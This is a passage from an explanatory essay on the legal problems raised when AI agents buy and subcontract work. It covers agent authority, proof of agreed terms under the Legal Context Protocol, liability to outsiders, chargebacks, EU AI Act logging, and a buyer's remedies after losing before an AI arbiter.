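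Invented citations are easy to check, but if an arbitrator signed an AI draft without reviewing it and its citations were accurate, the loser might have no evidence of the missing review. A marketplace could keep the draft and the arbitrator's changes, record the time between them, and disclose these records if a party challenged the award.

### Authority, consent and notice

Neither the buyer's agent nor the seller's can sue, owe money or be a party to a case. Fisher and McCormack write that an agent has no independent legal existence, so what matters is whose authority it acts under and how far that authority extends. Its actions can still create a contract. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. The Act allows electronic agents to form contracts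 even if no person reviewed the terms.

A court may still have to decide whether an agent bound its principal to a particular term. The buyer's mandate let its agent spend up to $2,500 on labelled data. If the mandate did not cover giving up the right to go to court, the buyer could argue that its agent had no authority to accept an AI arbiter. The seller might reply that the buyer had made its agent appear to have that authority, or that the buyer ratified the clause (approved it afterwards) by taking its complaint to the arbiter. ADRP's rule that only principals or their delegates can file disputes would make ratification easier to prove, because someone at the company would have chosen to use the arbiter.

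Notice is harder to establish when only software reads the terms. Courts developed their rules around people who browse, click and check out. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* observes that agents spread these acts over time and across systems. It adds that a court can still decide whether a principal is bound without deciding whether a machine has intentions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) recommends recording what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. It also advises merchants to show the customer their terms before the agent completes the purchase. For an arbiter clause, the mandate could similarly state which arbiters the agent may accept and for what sums.

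Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a law professor, argue that markets are unlikely to fill these gaps on their own. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, their paper predicts that if the gaps remain, courts will apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) adds that one error repeated across thousands or millions of transactions could lead to class actions. The association sells private dispute resolution, so it stands to benefit from such concerns. Hoffman also notes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technologies before, one case at a time, so slow adaptation is as plausible as breakdown.

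### Liability to outsiders

A ruling between the buyer and the seller does not bind the labelling agent's owner, which took no part. The companies' contracts are also little help if the harm falls on someone who is not a party to them. If the labelling agent accidentally publishes the customer messages, for example, those customers may have no contract with either the seller or the labelling agent's owner.

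California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't specify how to divide responsibility when several companies' systems interact. Product liability law also fits poorly, because it assumes a manufacturer chose the parts of its product in advance. Here the seller's agent chose the labelling agent during the job, and its developer may never have heard of either company.

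Srinivasan suggests several rules that legislators could adopt. If the customers lost $9,000, joint and several liability would let them collect the full amount from any company found liable, which could then seek to recover the others' shares from them. Proportional fault might instead require the labelling company to pay $6,000 and the seller $3,000. A rebuttable presumption would hold the developer of the agent that delegated the work primarily responsible, unless the developer could show otherwise. Joint and several liability protects the customers best if one company is insolvent. Proportional fault requires the most detailed record of what each agent did.

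### The Legal Context Protocol

A court needs to know which terms applied before it can decide whether the buyer agreed to an AI arbiter. The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a company led by David Fisher, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 to make those terms provable. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among its founding contributors.

Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a draft from before the launch, requires very little. A seller places a small file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to a downloadable document containing its terms. The seller can then add further protection. Legal Context Protocol drafts describe four levels:

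1. The agent can find the terms, and buying implies that it accepts them.
2. The seller publishes a hash of the terms, and the transaction record includes it.
3. The buyer's key signs the hash, along with the time and details of the agreement.
4. The file also identifies a dispute procedure, a jurisdiction and a legal contact.

At the second level, the buyer's agent would download the terms before paying and check that their hash matched the one the seller quoted. If it did, the hash would go into the payment record and each side would keep a copy of the terms. If the seller later changed its terms, the old hash would still identify the version that governed the sale. But nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, so a buyer that lost its copy might have to ask the seller for one.

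The protocol does not determine whether the terms are binding. The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* acknowledges that there is no binding authority on whether an agent that buys at the first level has accepted the terms on its principal's behalf. A signature is better evidence of consent, but the agent may still have lacked authority to consent.

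The association also has a commercial interest in how people use the protocol. Legal Context Protocol documents describe a tool that connects the dispute field to the association's services, and they contrast the association's awards with "algorithmic dispute resolution". Human arbitrators' awards do have a firmer legal basis, but the comparison also advertises the association's product. The standard is free to use, and parties can name a different forum.

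### Chargebacks and consumer rights

A buyer that paid by card may be able to recover the money without the arbiter by requesting a chargeback. The buyer disputes the payment with its bank, which can reclaim the money from the seller through the card network. The banks and the network never agreed to accept the arbiter's ruling, so it does not bind them, though the seller could submit it as evidence.

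When a cardholder denies authorising a payment, the merchant usually bears the loss unless it can prove authorisation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that there is no accepted way to prove this when an agent made the payment. The buyer's signed mandate would help the seller in such a dispute, but not in one over defective labels.

A buyer that fairly lost a dispute could also misuse a chargeback. The seller might then sue the buyer for breaking its promise to accept the ruling. Payments in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, may be irreversible. That would protect the seller from this tactic but leave an honest buyer without chargebacks as a remedy.

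The buyer in the sale is a company, but someone buying for private use may have rights that no contract can remove. Legal Context Protocol documents say that consumer law can override otherwise valid terms. In the European Union, for example, consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, with some exceptions. They would keep that right even if an arbiter enforced a "no returns" clause.

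### Logging and human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its main logging and oversight duties on high-risk uses of AI. These include helping courts interpret facts and law, and similar work in alternative dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI arbiter that issues binding rulings could therefore be high-risk. An agent that buys data or labels customer messages usually would not be, so the Act might not require the records needed to judge its work.

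A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. Its provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for a dispute, because a buyer often has years to sue for breach of contract. The Act also requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. An arbiter that moved money before anyone could intervene would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

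These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as dispute resolution and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Subcontracting remains a problem. Srinivasan notes that the Act assigns duties to providers and deployers, but a company that deploys an agent may not know which other agents that agent has called on.

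### If the buyer loses

Suppose the contract clearly defines the 16 mixed messages as complaints, but the AI arbiter accepts the label "refund request" and rules for the seller. Under the escrow terms, the buyer loses its $2,000 and its $500 bond. The seller has been paid, so it has no need to go to court.

The buyer should first check whether the marketplace allows an appeal, since the deadline may be only a day or two away. If it paid by card, it can also ask its bank for a chargeback. That might recover the $2,000 but probably not the bond.

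The buyer could then sue the seller in a state court for delivering bad labels. The seller would answer that the buyer had promised to accept the arbiter's decision. The buyer could dispute its agent's authority, but that argument would be weaker because the buyer filed the claim itself. A better argument would be that the arbiter ignored the definition the contract required it to apply. A court might consider this if it saw the ruling as a contractual decision, but would probably refuse if it saw the ruling as an arbitral award, because misreading a contract is not normally a reason to vacate an award. The buyer would therefore benefit from Evans's argument that an AI ruling is not an award.

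If a human arbitrator had signed the ruling, the buyer's position would be worse. The buyer could ask for correction of a clerical error, but not for a new decision on the labels. Adams and Reese's *AI in Arbitration* concludes that a party which thinks AI improperly influenced an award may have few options besides asking a court to vacate it. Under the FAA, the buyer would have three months to ask. It could look for signs that the arbitrator never checked the draft, such as references to contract clauses that do not exist.

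A lawsuit also has to be worth its cost. If fees and staff time came to $500 and a win recovered the full $2,500, the buyer should sue only if its chance of winning exceeded 20%. If it also needed a lawyer for $3,000 and could not recover that cost, it would lose money even if it won. The buyer must be able to identify the seller, too. A certificate linking the seller's agent to a registered company would show the buyer whom to sue. If the buyer had only a cryptocurrency wallet with no known owner, it might be unable to sue anyone, even with a good case.
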